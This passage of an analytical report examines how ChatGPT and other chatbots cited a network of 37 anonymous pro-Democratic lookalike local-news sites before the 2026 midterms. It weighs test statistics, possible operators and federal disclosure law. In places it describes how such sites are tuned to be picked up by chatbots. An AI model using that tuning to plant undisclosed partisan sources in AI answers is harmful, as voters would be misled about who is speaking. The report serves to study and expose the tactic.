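| Google's AI Overview, the summary above the results | No mention of the sites |

All 19 answers that cited the sites cited at least one lookalike or state-level site. None relied on an opinion site alone, although each of the ten House candidates had an opinion site. A question about a candidate's plans probably matches a news-style article better than it matches an appeal to vote for that candidate.

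ChatGPT cited the Wolverine State Report every time for the five Michigan city council candidates on that site, which doesn't quite fit the count of two state-level citations. If NPR asked five questions about these candidates and the site counts as state-level, there should be at least five. NPR may have asked about the council candidates separately, covered several in one question, or counted the site among the lookalikes. These possibilities make little difference to the overall result. If five of the 37 questions were about city councils, ChatGPT cited the network in 14 of the other 32 answers, or 44 percent.

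### What 19 out of 37 can show

Nineteen out of 37 is 51 percent, but chance can easily shift a figure based on so few questions. If NPR had drawn its questions at random from everything voters ask ChatGPT about these races, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 67 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval, using the Wilson method, which suits small samples).

NPR's questions weren't a random sample, though, because its reporters wrote them, apparently with the network's candidates in mind. Only ten of the 435 House races, about 2 percent, had a lookalike site, and voters elsewhere had much less reason to see one. The topics matter too, since Chen and Koudas found that pages that closely match a question tend to be cited more. A question about affordability suits a site with articles on a candidate's affordability plan, but someone who asked when the candidates would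 debate might never have seen a link to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The 51 percent therefore applies to NPR's questions and shouldn't be read as an estimate of what voters saw.

The answers probably weren't independent either. If all the questions concerned the ten House races, there were nearly four per race, and ChatGPT's searches about one race would often return the same few pages. In the extreme case, where all or none of the answers about a race cited the network, NPR would have had the equivalent of ten observations, and the interval would widen to roughly 25 to 77 percent.

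NPR asked each question only once, though it acknowledged that a chatbot can give significantly different answers to the same question. If a question produces a link to the Beacon half the time, chance decides whether a single run records a citation. These chance differences tend to cancel out in the total over 37 questions, but not in individual answers, so the test is a poor guide to which races or topics the network did best on.

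These limits matter less for the more modest claim that ChatGPT readily cited the network when asked about races the sites covered. Nineteen answers cited it, which is too many for a rare accident, and a handful would have been enough to show that ChatGPT could use a five-week-old site as a source.

### Why Google's services may have done better

Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between ChatGPT and Gemini. Even if all seven of Gemini's refusals fell on questions where ChatGPT cited the network, ChatGPT cited it on at least 12 questions that Gemini answered without citing it. If the two chatbots were equally likely to cite these sites, and the questions were independent, the same chatbot would be the only one to cite the network on all 12 in only about one in 2,000 tests.

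Google may have dealt with the sites before NPR ran its questions. VisionHeight's report showed that in early October at least one of them appeared on Google's first page of results, above Ballotpedia, a long-established online encyclopedia of American politics. Google spokesperson Davis Thompson told NPR the company had detected a policy violation in that case and taken "swift action." Thompson also said Google's generative AI features build on its search rankings, "which are designed to show high quality content and block spam and abuse."

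If so, the clean results for Gemini, AI Overview and ordinary search are closer to one finding than to three, since a site that Google demotes in search should also become less visible to its AI products. The date of Google's action and the number of sites affected also matter, but Bot Mutiny gives no date and describes a violation in only one instance. If Google acted before October 22, NPR tested Google's services after a cleanup, and the results are weak evidence of how they would handle a similar network that nobody had noticed. The early October ranking suggests that Google's automatic defenses had missed at least one site for a while.

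### The repeat test after OpenAI replied

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the variety of ChatGPT's sources lets people explore and reach their own judgments. He added that when someone raises a problem, "we take action to improve our model responses." NPR reported that it was unclear what OpenAI had changed since learning of the sites.

After receiving this reply, NPR ran one query five times, and ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon every time. That is surprisingly consistent, given how little ChatGPT's citations overlapped when Chen and Koudas repeated a question. Still, five citations in five runs is compatible with a true citation rate as low as about 57 percent. NPR also seems to have repeated a question that had already produced a link to the Beacon. The repeats make it unlikely that the original link was a fluke, but they provide little evidence about the other 36 questions.

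ChatGPT cited the Beacon in all five repeats. In some of them it again credited Sean McCann with the most detailed affordability plan, but in others it didn't.

The Beacon may have led ChatGPT to rank McCann first, but a citation can't prove that. McCann may have published the most detailed plan, and ChatGPT could have ranked him first based on his campaign site alone. A better test would ask the same question many times with the Beacon in the search results and many times with it removed. If McCann ranked lower whenever the Beacon was missing, the site would be the likely cause of his higher ranking.

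### NewsGuard's audit

ChatGPT was citing other local-news lookalikes before this network had much chance to appear in its answers. In September 2026, NewsGuard analysts published an audit in *Politico* of 168 answers from seven chatbots. The prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 percent of the answers cited at least one partisan lookalike, and only one of the 168 identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7 percent of the answers, a lookalike was the only source the chatbot named in the text.

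The 168 answers work out to 24 per chatbot, so the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan lookalike | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |

Gemini cited none of the 37 sites in NPR's October test, but it cited lookalikes in 10 of 24 answers in NewsGuard's, so it evidently has no general ability to screen them out. That makes it more likely that the October result was specific to these 37 sites, either because Google had acted against them or because they had never ranked well for NPR's questions.

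ChatGPT cited the sites at the highest rate in both tests. With 24 answers per chatbot, its lead over Copilot and Perplexity could easily be due to chance, but its lead over Grok is less likely to be.

NewsGuard's 48.2 percent is close to NPR's 51 percent but doesn't confirm it. NewsGuard pooled seven chatbots and counted a wider range of sites, while NPR's figure covers one chatbot and one network. NewsGuard's audit also came out ten days after the network's domains were registered, so it almost certainly measured citations of other sites. For ChatGPT alone, NewsGuard's figure was 70.8 percent. The difference between that and NPR's 51 percent doesn't show that ChatGPT improved between September and October, because the two tests used different questions and sites.

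In the audit, left-leaning lookalikes appeared in 36.3 percent of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard pointed out that the progressive networks had published much more often in the period it examined, so the gap may reflect the supply of articles rather than a preference in the chatbots. NPR's test can't distinguish between these explanations because it covered only one network, which mostly promotes Democrats.

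Two of the publications in NewsGuard's examples were competing in Alaska's Senate race. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet, had reported that American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent also had to explain that it was not associated with the similarly named Alaska Independent. The Alaska Independent was also fairly new, having registered its domain on May 30, but a chatbot could have found its backer in published reporting. No such reporting existed for the Kalamazoo Beacon when NPR ran its test.

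NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the audit's results. It charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and a finding that chatbots rarely disclose partisan ties makes the product look more useful. *Politico* didn't repeat the audit. NPR's finding about ChatGPT gives it some support, because NPR's reporters tested different sites with their own questions and also got frequent citations.

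In a separate test in August, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. A chatbot can correct that false premise if other sources contradict it. But NPR's question about affordability had no false premise to correct, and a one-sided article about McCann can be accurate in every sentence. Being able to spot false claims therefore does little to protect against a lookalike site that mainly leaves out the other candidates.

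### The Washington Post's test of voter guides

A much larger test by The Washington Post found that chatbots relied heavily on a different kind of new website. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, a reference guide to thousands of candidates that Ben Torres Ezrick built with AI agents. Ezrick, who has held senior roles at Google, Zoom and the video platform Rumble, wanted chatbots to use the site. The Ballot Brief has a known founder and doesn't pose as a local newspaper.

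The Post and the data firm Promptwatch tested chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity. They gave each chatbot an address in each of the country's roughly 3,100 counties and asked for a guide to every race there, including what the candidates said about the biggest issues. Microsoft's Copilot cited the Ballot Brief in 75 percent of its answers. ChatGPT cited it in 22 percent of its answers, more often than it cited any other source in September.

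The Post's figure is far more precise than NPR's, because a sample of about 3,100 answers has a margin of error of only about 1.5 percentage points at ChatGPT's rate. But the Post used a single request for every place, asking about every race and every major issue at once. Few voters would ask that, and it favors a site with profiles of thousands of candidates. The Post also counted each county equally, so a rural county with a few hundred residents has the same weight as Los Angeles County. NPR asked more varied questions but about far fewer places, and neither sample represents what voters typed.

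The two tests also counted different things. The Post's 22 percent is the rate for one website on one request, so the 51 percent for lookalikes doesn't show that they were more than twice as influential as AI-written voter guides. The Post also found that chatbots regularly cited two other small sites that depend on AI, DecodeTheVote and Smarter.Vote.

Another study from October, conducted by Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, measured accuracy instead of sources. It tested seven chatbots and found that 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). ChatGPT erred about one time in ten and Claude one time in three. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones for Michigan's 4th District,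 where McCann was running. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. ChatGPT's fairly good result doesn't conflict with its high rates in the citation tests, because a chatbot can give the right deadline and still use a partisan site for a question about candidates.

### How quickly the rates changed

After the Post shared its results with OpenAI, ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 4 percent of its answers in another round of tests, down from 22 percent. OpenAI sent the Post, a content partner, the same sentence about taking action that it gave NPR. The drop makes it plausible that OpenAI can reduce citations of a particular site within days. ChatGPT was still citing the Beacon after OpenAI replied to NPR, although a change might have taken longer to reach users.

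But OpenAI may not be responsible for the whole drop. Two researchers who had led analytics for Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign discovered that Ballotpedia had been blocking ChatGPT. Ballotpedia's chief executive, Leslie Graves, blamed faulty security settings and said the block had ended the week before the article appeared. That was also the week the Post gave OpenAI its results. ChatGPT may have relied less on the Ballot Brief once it could read Ballotpedia again.

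NPR ran its test in the same week, so the block may have affected its results too. If ChatGPT couldn't read Ballotpedia on October 22 and 23, the Kalamazoo Beacon and the other lookalikes had one fewer serious competitor. The five repeat runs probably took place after the block ended, and ChatGPT still cited the Beacon in all of them. This suggests the block doesn't fully explain the citations, at least for the question NPR repeated.

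Claude changed in the opposite direction, relying on established nonprofit voter guides in the Post's initial test and later linking frequently to the Ballot Brief. Anthropic didn't explain the change, but said it had tested its models and strengthened their safeguards ahead of the midterms. Microsoft said it was looking into Copilot's results. Because rates changed this much within weeks, NPR's figures are best read as a record of two days in October. A test in the last days before the election could have produced quite different numbers for ChatGPT or Gemini.

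### From a citation to a vote

A lookalike site can affect an election through a chatbot only if a voter asks a relevant question, the site's material changes the answer, and the answer changes how the voter behaves. NPR's test measured citations, which are evidence that ChatGPT retrieved the sites and presented them as sources. It didn't measure how many voters asked such questions or what they did afterwards.

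A mistake can sometimes show that a cited site affected a chatbot's answer. The Ballot Brief wrongly credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error to the Post. Copilot probably got the claim from the Ballot Brief, since few other sources are likely to have made the same mistake. There is no similar evidence that ChatGPT's praise of McCann's plan came from the Beacon.

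Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, worries about how much influence the Ballot Brief gives one person, and notes that Ezrick used to work at Rumble, which Werdmuller calls far-right. That is a reason to check the site for bias, but the Post documented factual errors and missing information, not a partisan slant. Even a slanted source would not necessarily slant the chatbot's answer, because the chatbot may combine it with other sources.

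OpenAI's defense depends on people looking at the sources. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* cites research finding that people are less likely to click on links when a search gives them an AI-written summary. If the same is true of ChatGPT, most people who saw a link to the Beacon would never have opened it, so they couldn't have noticed that all its stories were about McCann. The wording of the answer would then matter much more than the site. Brookings also notes that chatbots can influence opinions through personalized conversation, but that research doesn't show that citing a lookalike site changes anyone's vote.

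When reporters pressed five chatbots in another NPR test, four came close to making endorsements by listing candidates to vote for. A partisan site could matter more as a source for such a list than for an answer about a single policy. Bot Mutiny's account of that test doesn't connect the lists to any of the 37 sites.

The number of people who might have seen the network's material is also hard to estimate. About half of American adults use chatbots and roughly four in ten use them to search for information, according to Pew Research Center figures in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Novaknown reports that 13 percent told Pew they get news from chatbots. A House district has roughly 600,000 adults, so 13 percent would be about 78,000 people. Only some of them would use ChatGPT, and fewer would ask it about their House race in the seven weeks between the sites' launch and election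 day.

Ezrick told Duncan and Schaul that Microsoft's AI had drawn on the Ballot Brief over 680,000 times within 30 days, and the founder of Smarter.Vote said that AI bots had cited his site 1.7 million times. These totals may include automated requests and answers that nobody read closely, so they don't show how many voters the sites reached. No comparable figures are public for the 37 sites, though the operator's server logs would probably show how often ChatGPT fetched each page.

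## Who ran the network, and who paid for it?

Nobody has publicly identified the operator or a funder. According to Bot Mutiny, NPR could not find or reach the people who ran the sites, and the few answers it got from Democrats rule out very little.

### Denials and unanswered questions

JoAnna Mendoza, one of the ten House candidates with a lookalike site, told NPR that she was not behind the websites and did not know who was. Sean McCann did not respond. Bot Mutiny doesn't say whether NPR contacted the other eight.

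The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), the party's official campaign arm for House races, denied in a phone call that it was involved. NPR also asked three Democratic super PACs, American Bridge 21st Century, Tomorrow Together and House Majority PAC, but none responded. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of the candidates.

Their silence, like McCann's, is not evidence of involvement. Campaign press offices ignore many questions in the last days before an election, and a group that knows nothing about these obscure websites gains little by appearing in a story about them. NPR probably approached these groups because they are obvious sources on House races. Bot Mutiny reports nothing that connects any of them to the sites.

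The denials are more informative, but each covers only the person or committee that made it. The DCCC would have taken a risk by lying to NPR, because a single invoice could later expose the lie. But the committee may not know what every contractor, donor or friendly group is doing. Mendoza may not know either, because outside supporters often help candidates without telling them.

### Developments since October 30

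News and web searches on December 6, 2026, five weeks after NPR's article, found no named owner, no payment linked to the network, no complaint to an election authority and no report that any of the sites had gone offline. The searches were brief and did not cover campaign finance filings or the sites themselves, so a relevant payment may already be in those filings, and some sites may have gone offline without anyone reporting it.

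Federal political committees had to file their post-election reports by December 3, which left journalists very little time to go through them. A payment for the network could also be hard to recognize, because a campaign's payment to a consulting firm for "digital services" could have bought several fake newspapers or just an email list. Researchers at the Tow Center had trouble matching payments in public records to particular services even though they knew which companies belonged to Metric Media, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Pink slime network gets $1.6M election boost from PACs*. In this case, nobody knows which company to look for.

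### How reporters found the owners of similar sites

Reporters have identified the owners of other lookalike sites, each time by following a clue to a person or organization outside the network.

The South Florida Standard is the closest technical parallel, although it wasn't a campaign site. *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (Payne, 2026) describes how it published three stories a day under the names of journalists who did not exist. AI produced their headshots and biographies, and created their stories by rewriting articles from real news outlets.

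Casey Frechette, a journalism professor at the University of South Florida, linked the Standard to two more sites, the Charleston Sentinel and the San Francisco Download. All three had the same source code and overlapping lists of reporters. At least nine of the reporters had the same names as people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. WLRN (2026) reported that Frechette was "99% confident" that the sites were in the same network and had the same operator.

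That finding, like the one about the 37 sites, established a common operator without naming it. Links in the code led to The Discoverability Company, a Philadelphia firm that improves its clients' online reputations. Its founder is Drew Chapin, a former startup chief executive who had pleaded guilty to defrauding investors.

When the reporters first sent questions, an unnamed administrator denied any connection to Chapin. In a statement quoted in Mediaite's *Florida News Site Shuts Down After Getting Busted for Fake AI Reporters*, the administrator said the Standard had "no corporate owner" and that the plan was to build up its standing with search engines and sell it to an investor in web addresses. Chapin later admitted owning the Standard and said he had 17 such sites in total, according to Futurism's *Sloperation Down*. By late September the Standard was offline, and its address redirected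 visitors to the investigation, as Payne (2026) noted in *How we cracked the code on an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’*.

The Alaska Navigator and five other sites belong to One Nation, a nonprofit that works with the Senate Republicans' main super PAC and has given it more than $70 million this election cycle. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* identified all six through the disclosures on their Meta ads. The ads named One Nation as the group that paid for them, but not as the owner of the sites. The Navigator disclosed its ownership only in small, faint type at the bottom of its pages.

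The Navigator's domain record exposed a false history. The address was registered on March 20, 2026, but the site carried an article dated January. The source code showed that the article came from FakerPress, a tool for generating dummy content. The owner's name came from the ads and the footer rather than the domain record.

Company records helped reporters trace the 51 or more Democratic sites from 2022. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) reported that the articles came from writers at a Washington media operation run by prominent Democratic operatives. Nerozzi's *Democratic operatives disguise partisan websites as local news to influence midterms* (2022), published by Fox News, reported that a for-profit company called Local Report Inc. held the individual sites. Such a company has to file incorporation papers, which can give reporters a date, an address and sometimes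 the names of officers.

Reporters could trace some of Lincoln Media's sites through their privacy policies, which disclosed whose projects they were. They also connected Lincoln Media to the California Courier, whose stated mission on Facebook was "transparency." Lincoln Media did not respond to questions about the Courier, and neither did the site's writers or the Lincoln Club, a conservative group, according to The Markup.

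These methods depend on different mistakes or disclosures by the owner, so they would not all work on the 37 sites:

| Earlier case | What led to the owner | Was the same route open here? |
|---|---|---|
| South Florida Standard | Links in the source code | Yes. NPR examined source code, but Bot Mutiny mentions no link to a company or person |
| One Nation | Disclosures on Meta ads | Only if the operator bought ads. Bot Mutiny mentions none |
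| Local Report Inc. | Company records | Only with a company name to look up. Bot Mutiny gives none |
| Lincoln Media | Privacy policies | Yes, if the sites had them. Bot Mutiny doesn't mention any |

Bot Mutiny's summary is short, so NPR may have tried more of these routes than the summary mentions. NPR's reporters reviewed the sites looking for an owner, so they are very unlikely to have missed a name in a footer or a privacy policy. They could more easily have missed an ad that ran for a few days, or a link in the code of one page out of several hundred. Anyone with the list of 37 names could search for them in Meta's public library of political ads.

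Chatbots may also have made ad disclosures less useful for identifying who runs such sites. One Nation spent between $198,900 and $274,640 promoting its six sites on Meta's platforms, because few people would otherwise have seen them, and the resulting disclosures identified One Nation. ChatGPT showed people links to the Kalamazoo Beacon for free, so its operator may never have needed to buy an ad.

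### Possible operators

The network's technical features do little to narrow the list of possible operators. Optimizing for AI answers includes everything traditional search optimization requires, according to WTOP, so any competent search-marketing firm would have most of the skills. Campaigns were already learning to write FAQ-style pages. Model Republic, a Substack newsletter, found permissions for AI crawlers and an llms.txt file on Acutus Wire, an apparently AI-written news site.

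The choice of candidates is more revealing because it ranges from competitive House races to city council and judicial races, and any explanation has to account for both.

The House races are the best evidence that **a party-aligned group** was behind the network. A national Democratic group would concentrate on competitive districts, and Democratic operatives had built larger networks of lookalikes in 2022. Such a group also had a motive to publish friendly coverage, because Republicans were trying to define Democratic challengers before the challengers could define themselves, according to Axios' *House GOP super PAC puts Democratic challengers in starring roles* (2026). One 30-second ad used Mendoza's name four times and called her "an extreme liberal lobbyist." Friendly articles about her record could have countered that message when voters looked her up.

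But a group trying to win the House has no obvious reason to promote candidates for city council. The DCCC's denial is evidence that the committee wasn't involved, but it doesn't cover every group that shares its goals. In September, House Majority PAC was advertising in 11 races, mostly to tie Republicans to President Trump and blame them for the cost of health care, groceries and gas. The Beacon's stories, by contrast, are all about McCann. This difference is weak evidence against the PAC's involvement, because an organization can run attack ads and publish flattering articles at the same time.

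A match between the ten districts and the races that Democratic groups were funding would be weak evidence of a connection to the party. Newspapers and election analysts publish lists of competitive races, so a volunteer with no such connection could have chosen the same ten.

**A political consultant** may have run the network. Consultants work for candidates at several levels, which could explain why House challengers and council candidates ended up in one network. They also faced growing demand for this sort of work. If the candidates were clients, campaign finance reports should show that some of them paid the same firm.

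One small consultant is unlikely to have had ten clients in competitive House races, though, and Mendoza's denial is evidence that her campaign didn't order the sites. A consultant might instead have had a few real clients and added better-known candidates to make the network look more substantial. No candidate has publicly said they hired anyone to build the sites, but this is weak evidence that none did, because the public accounts cover so few of the candidates.

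A company that wanted to sell chatbot optimization to campaigns could have built the network as a sample of its work. This would explain why the sites cover so many kinds of office, since the company wouldn't need the candidates' consent for a demonstration. It would also explain why the sites use so many features that marketers recommend for chatbots, including some that probably don't help.

A vendor would want evidence that the product worked. Tools for collecting it already existed, including Caucus AI, built by the chief analytics officers of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. It stores answers from Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about candidates in each state and shows which sources they use, according to NOTUS. Nothing connects Caucus AI or its creators to the 37 sites. The stored answers might show when ChatGPT began citing the sites, and that timing could be compared with the dates of any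 sales pitch that came to light.

The main objection to the idea that the network was a sales demonstration is that no company had claimed it by December 6, even though NPR had reported a result that a salesperson would want to quote. The company could have been showing the sites to clients privately, or NPR's unflattering coverage might have deterred it from claiming them. A vendor hoping to sell to both parties would also have had reason to include some Republicans in House races, but Bot Mutiny mentions none.

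**A lone supporter** could have done all of this. Chapin told reporters that each of his sites took a $10 domain and less than 20 minutes of work, according to Futurism. At that rate, 37 sites would take up to about 12 hours. VisionHeight says the sites went up in a single evening, but a template or script prepared beforehand could have made the work much faster. Ben Torres Ezrick had used AI agents to build profiles of thousands of candidates for the Ballot Brief, so 37 sites would not have required a large staff.

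A lone supporter could also have chosen candidates for personal reasons, which would make the council races less puzzling. Both sites that Bot Mutiny names, the Kalamazoo Beacon and the Wolverine State Report, are aimed at Michigan. This might mean the operator had ties to the state, or only that NPR chose Michigan for its examples. A supporter working alone would have needed some technical knowledge, but not necessarily political experience. None of the evidence contradicts this explanation, partly because the explanation predicts so little.

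**Someone seeking to embarrass Democrats** may have been behind the network. Campaigns do secretly interfere in the other party's politics. Axios' *GOP sparks fury with apparent meddling in Democratic primaries* (2026) reported allegations that Republicans had used misleading PACs in Democratic primaries, including in New York's 17th District. In 2022, the Democratic groups DCCC and House Majority PAC also intervened in Republican primaries, though fairly openly. In 2024, Democrats may have more secretly supported PACs that boosted libertarians and other third-party conservatives.

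Those schemes, though, could work without publicity, because they tried to get voters to choose a weaker nominee or split the conservative vote. A fake pro-Democratic network would help Democrats until somebody exposed it, so the exposure would have to come before most people had voted. NPR's article appeared only four days before election day, after many people had voted early. Someone planning a scandal would probably also have left clues pointing to a Democratic organization. NPR found none, and it noted that most of the sites were openly partisan and linked to sources such as congressional voting records. The fact that Republicans could benefit from the story is not evidence that they created the sites.

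This last explanation is the least convincing of the five. A national party group would be plausible if the network included only the House sites, but it also included judges and council candidates, which fits a consultant, a vendor or a lone supporter better. The published evidence isn't enough to distinguish between those three. They also overlap, since a consultant who supports Democrats might build sites without being paid and later use them to attract clients.

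### Was there a separate funder?

The network may not have had an outside funder. At Chapin's price, 37 domains would cost about $370, and AI-written articles at the AutoBait operators' price might add roughly $1,300. Even with hosting, the whole network could plausibly have cost less than $2,000 in cash, not counting the operator's time. A single enthusiast could have paid that personally, and a consulting firm could have treated it as an ordinary marketing expense.

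Earlier networks were expensive enough to need donors. Columbia Journalism Review's *The non-profits and PACs that spent $14 million on the Metric Media* traced payments back to Richard Uihlein's groups and to organizations tied to the tech investor Peter Thiel and the oil and gas billionaire Tim Dunn. Money on that scale passes through several organizations, some of which have to file public reports. A few hundred dollars for web addresses might never be listed separately in such a report.

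The low cost doesn't prove that the operator acted alone. A client could have paid a consultant far more than the sites cost to build, particularly if the contract included research or, as in Visigent's pitch to the Minogue campaign, continual monitoring of chatbots' answers.

Identifying the operator might not reveal who paid. Popular Information established that One Nation ran the Alaska Navigator and its sister sites, but One Nation's donors are still unknown because nonprofits of its type don't have to disclose them. If a similar group ran the Kalamazoo Beacon, its donors could stay unknown too. If a consultant ran it, the client might be easier to trace, since campaigns and PACs list the firms they pay. But this would work only if the client was a committee that files such reports and the consultant was willing to say which payment covered the sites.

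## Was hiding the sponsor deceptive, and did the law require disclosure?

Posing as local news was probably deceptive, but it may have been legal. Federal law requires political committees to identify themselves on their websites. It imposes lighter duties on other groups and almost none on unpaid volunteers, so whether the 37 sites were legal depends mostly on who ran them.

### The argument over deception

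Renée DiResta told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns and their allies to optimize their messages for chatbots. She objected to the sites pretending to be news outlets, which she considers deceptive. Disclosing the funding "would be obviously the ethical thing to do here," she said, and the sites should at least have indicated that they were linked, according to Bot Mutiny.

Most of the sites didn't hide their politics, though, and their articles linked to voting records and other sources that readers could check. Patrick Warren, a professor at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, also told NPR that disguised advertising has a long history. In 2014, for example, a Republican group attacked Democratic candidates for Congress on 20 websites that resembled news sites, including one named the South Michigan Update (Michigan Public, 2014).

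Warren's point that the tactic is old makes the network less surprising, but an old tactic can still be dishonest, and Warren and DiResta may not disagree at all. The sites' open partisanship is a better defense, but it doesn't fully answer DiResta, because a site can be open about which candidate it prefers and still mislead people about who is speaking. That matters because praise from a local editor who has watched several candidates should count for more than the same praise from someone working for one of them.

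The Kalamazoo Beacon's description of itself is especially hard to defend, because the site promised "Reporting on Kalamazoo, southwest Michigan, and the issues shaping lakeshore communities" but wrote only about Sean McCann. Sites on the other side made similar promises. One Nation's Ohio Pulse offered "local news, investigative journalism, and community stories," according to Popular Information.

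The operator may have had a decent reason to stay anonymous, such as fear of harassment or of losing a job. American law protects some anonymous political writing. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. But an unsigned leaflet isn't presented as the work of a newspaper. The operator could also have followed DiResta's more modest suggestion without giving a name, by adding a line saying that the same people ran the Beacon and the opinion site about McCann. Readers would then have known that the two were not independent sources.

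### Would a notice reach someone who only reads the answer?

A notice on the Beacon's pages would have helped people who opened them, but many people who saw the link in ChatGPT probably never clicked it. They would have learned about the sponsor only if ChatGPT had mentioned it.

NewsGuard's September audit suggests that chatbots rarely identify the sites they cite as partisan, since only one answer did so. At least one site in the audit, the Alaska Navigator, disclosed its owner, though in faint type. Nobody appears to have added a sponsor notice to some pages and not others to test directly whether it changes chatbots' answers.

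A notice in an article's opening sentence might be more likely to reach the model than one in the footer, which text-extraction software often discards. The model could still leave the notice out of its answer. Chatbots usually show a site's name with the link, so a name like "Supporters of Sean McCann" would have told ChatGPT's users more than a notice at the bottom of the page.

A federal rule addresses a similar problem in small online ads. *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lets advertisers shorten a notice that would take up more than a quarter of the ad. The shortened version must still name who paid, and the full notice must be no more than one click away. The rule doesn't apply to chatbot citations, but it is a useful comparison. An answer that linked to the Beacon would put any notice on the site one click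 away, but the answer itself would not name who paid.

### When a website needs a "paid for by" notice

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) regulates money in federal elections. Its rules, summarized in the FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers*, require a notice on every website that a political committee makes available to the public, even if the site doesn't tell people how to vote. Political committees include candidates' campaigns, party committees, PACs and super PACs.

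If no candidate authorized the site, the notice has to say so. It also has to give the payer's full name and a street address, phone number or website address. A notice that is hard to read or easy to overlook doesn't meet the requirement.

The rules are much looser for other groups and individuals, who need a notice on "public communications" only if they ask for contributions or expressly advocate a candidate's election or defeat, with words such as "vote for McCann." eCFR's *Public communication* excludes internet material unless somebody places or promotes it for a fee on another person's website or platform. A group that isn't a political committee can therefore publish "vote for McCann" on its own website without saying who paid. The rules also require notices on "electioneering communications," but eCFR's *Electioneering communication* limits those to broadcast, cable and satellite.

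The FEC chose this approach deliberately. In the Federal Register (2006), it said the internet was a distinctive medium for political speech that warranted "a restrained regulatory approach." When it later updated its rules for online ads, it said it intended to regulate only communications that someone pays to place through an outlet that someone else ordinarily owns or controls.

The law has an odd result for chatbots. ChatGPT now carries ads, and an ad there urging people to vote for McCann would need a notice. But ChatGPT's citation of the Beacon didn't need one if the operator paid OpenAI nothing for it. Hiring a consultant to make chatbots more likely to cite the site probably wouldn't change that, because the rule on promotion refers to payments to the website or platform that distributes the material.

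### When spending must be reported

An independent expenditure is money spent on express advocacy without coordinating with the candidate. Political committees have to report all of theirs, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Independent expenditures by political committees* (2023). Other people and groups must file a report once they have spent more than $250 on a given election in a calendar year, according to eCFR's *How do political committees and other persons report independent expenditures?*

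The network might have been cheap enough to stay below that amount. If all 37 sites cost $2,000 in cash, the average was about $54 per site, or $108 for the two sites about each House candidate. At that cost, an operator would not have reached $250 in any House race, assuming each race counts as a separate election. But a consultant's fee would also count, and could easily take the total above the threshold.

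The total also depends on what the sites published. The ten opinion sites urged people to vote for their candidates, so their costs look like independent expenditures. A story about McCann's record might contain no express advocacy, in which case the cost of the Beacon might not count.

A second threshold could also affect whether the sites needed notices. Under eCFR's *Scope and Definitions*, a group becomes a political committee when its contributions or expenditures exceed $1,000 in a year. The Supreme Court has limited this to groups that a candidate controls or whose major purpose is electing candidates, but a group formed to run these sites would probably qualify. At $54 each, the ten opinion sites would cost $540 and all 20 House sites $1,080, so whether the group exceeded the threshold could depend on which sites counted. If it became a committee, it would need a notice on every site.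 One person acting alone can't become a political committee this way.

### The exemptions for volunteers and news outlets

Federal rules broadly protect unpaid internet activity. Under eCFR's *Exceptions to Contributions*, individuals don't make a contribution when they use their own time, or equipment and services such as software and domain names, to influence a federal election online. The exception covers activities such as blogging and creating or hosting a website, even if the volunteers coordinate with a candidate. Under a companion rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, such activity isn't an expenditure either.

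One unpaid supporter could therefore register 37 domains, fill the sites with articles from a language model and discuss the plan with McCann's campaign without filing a report. The exemption doesn't cover fees for placing material on someone else's platform if they are more than nominal, and it wouldn't cover the work of a writer whom the supporter paid.

eCFR's *News story, commentary, or editorial by the media* exempts the cost of carrying news or opinion from being treated as a contribution, and it explicitly includes websites. A parallel rule covers expenditures. Independently owned outlets don't have to be balanced, so an independent newspaper can support one candidate every day without reporting its costs to the FEC.

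If a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet, the exemption covers only genuine news stories that belong to a pattern of "reasonably equal coverage" of the opposing candidates. The Beacon could not meet that condition. If it were owned by a private company, that company could at least try to claim the broader exemption.

### Applying the rules to three possible operators

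Suppose the operator was a super PAC, a consultant working for a wealthy donor, or an unpaid volunteer. The same pages would be subject to different rules:

| Operator | Notice on the sites | Report of independent spending |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC | Required on every site | Required |
| Consultant paid by a donor | Not required, unless the donor is a political committee or the group becomes one | Required above $250 per election, unless the news exemption applies |
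| Unpaid volunteer | Not required | Not required |

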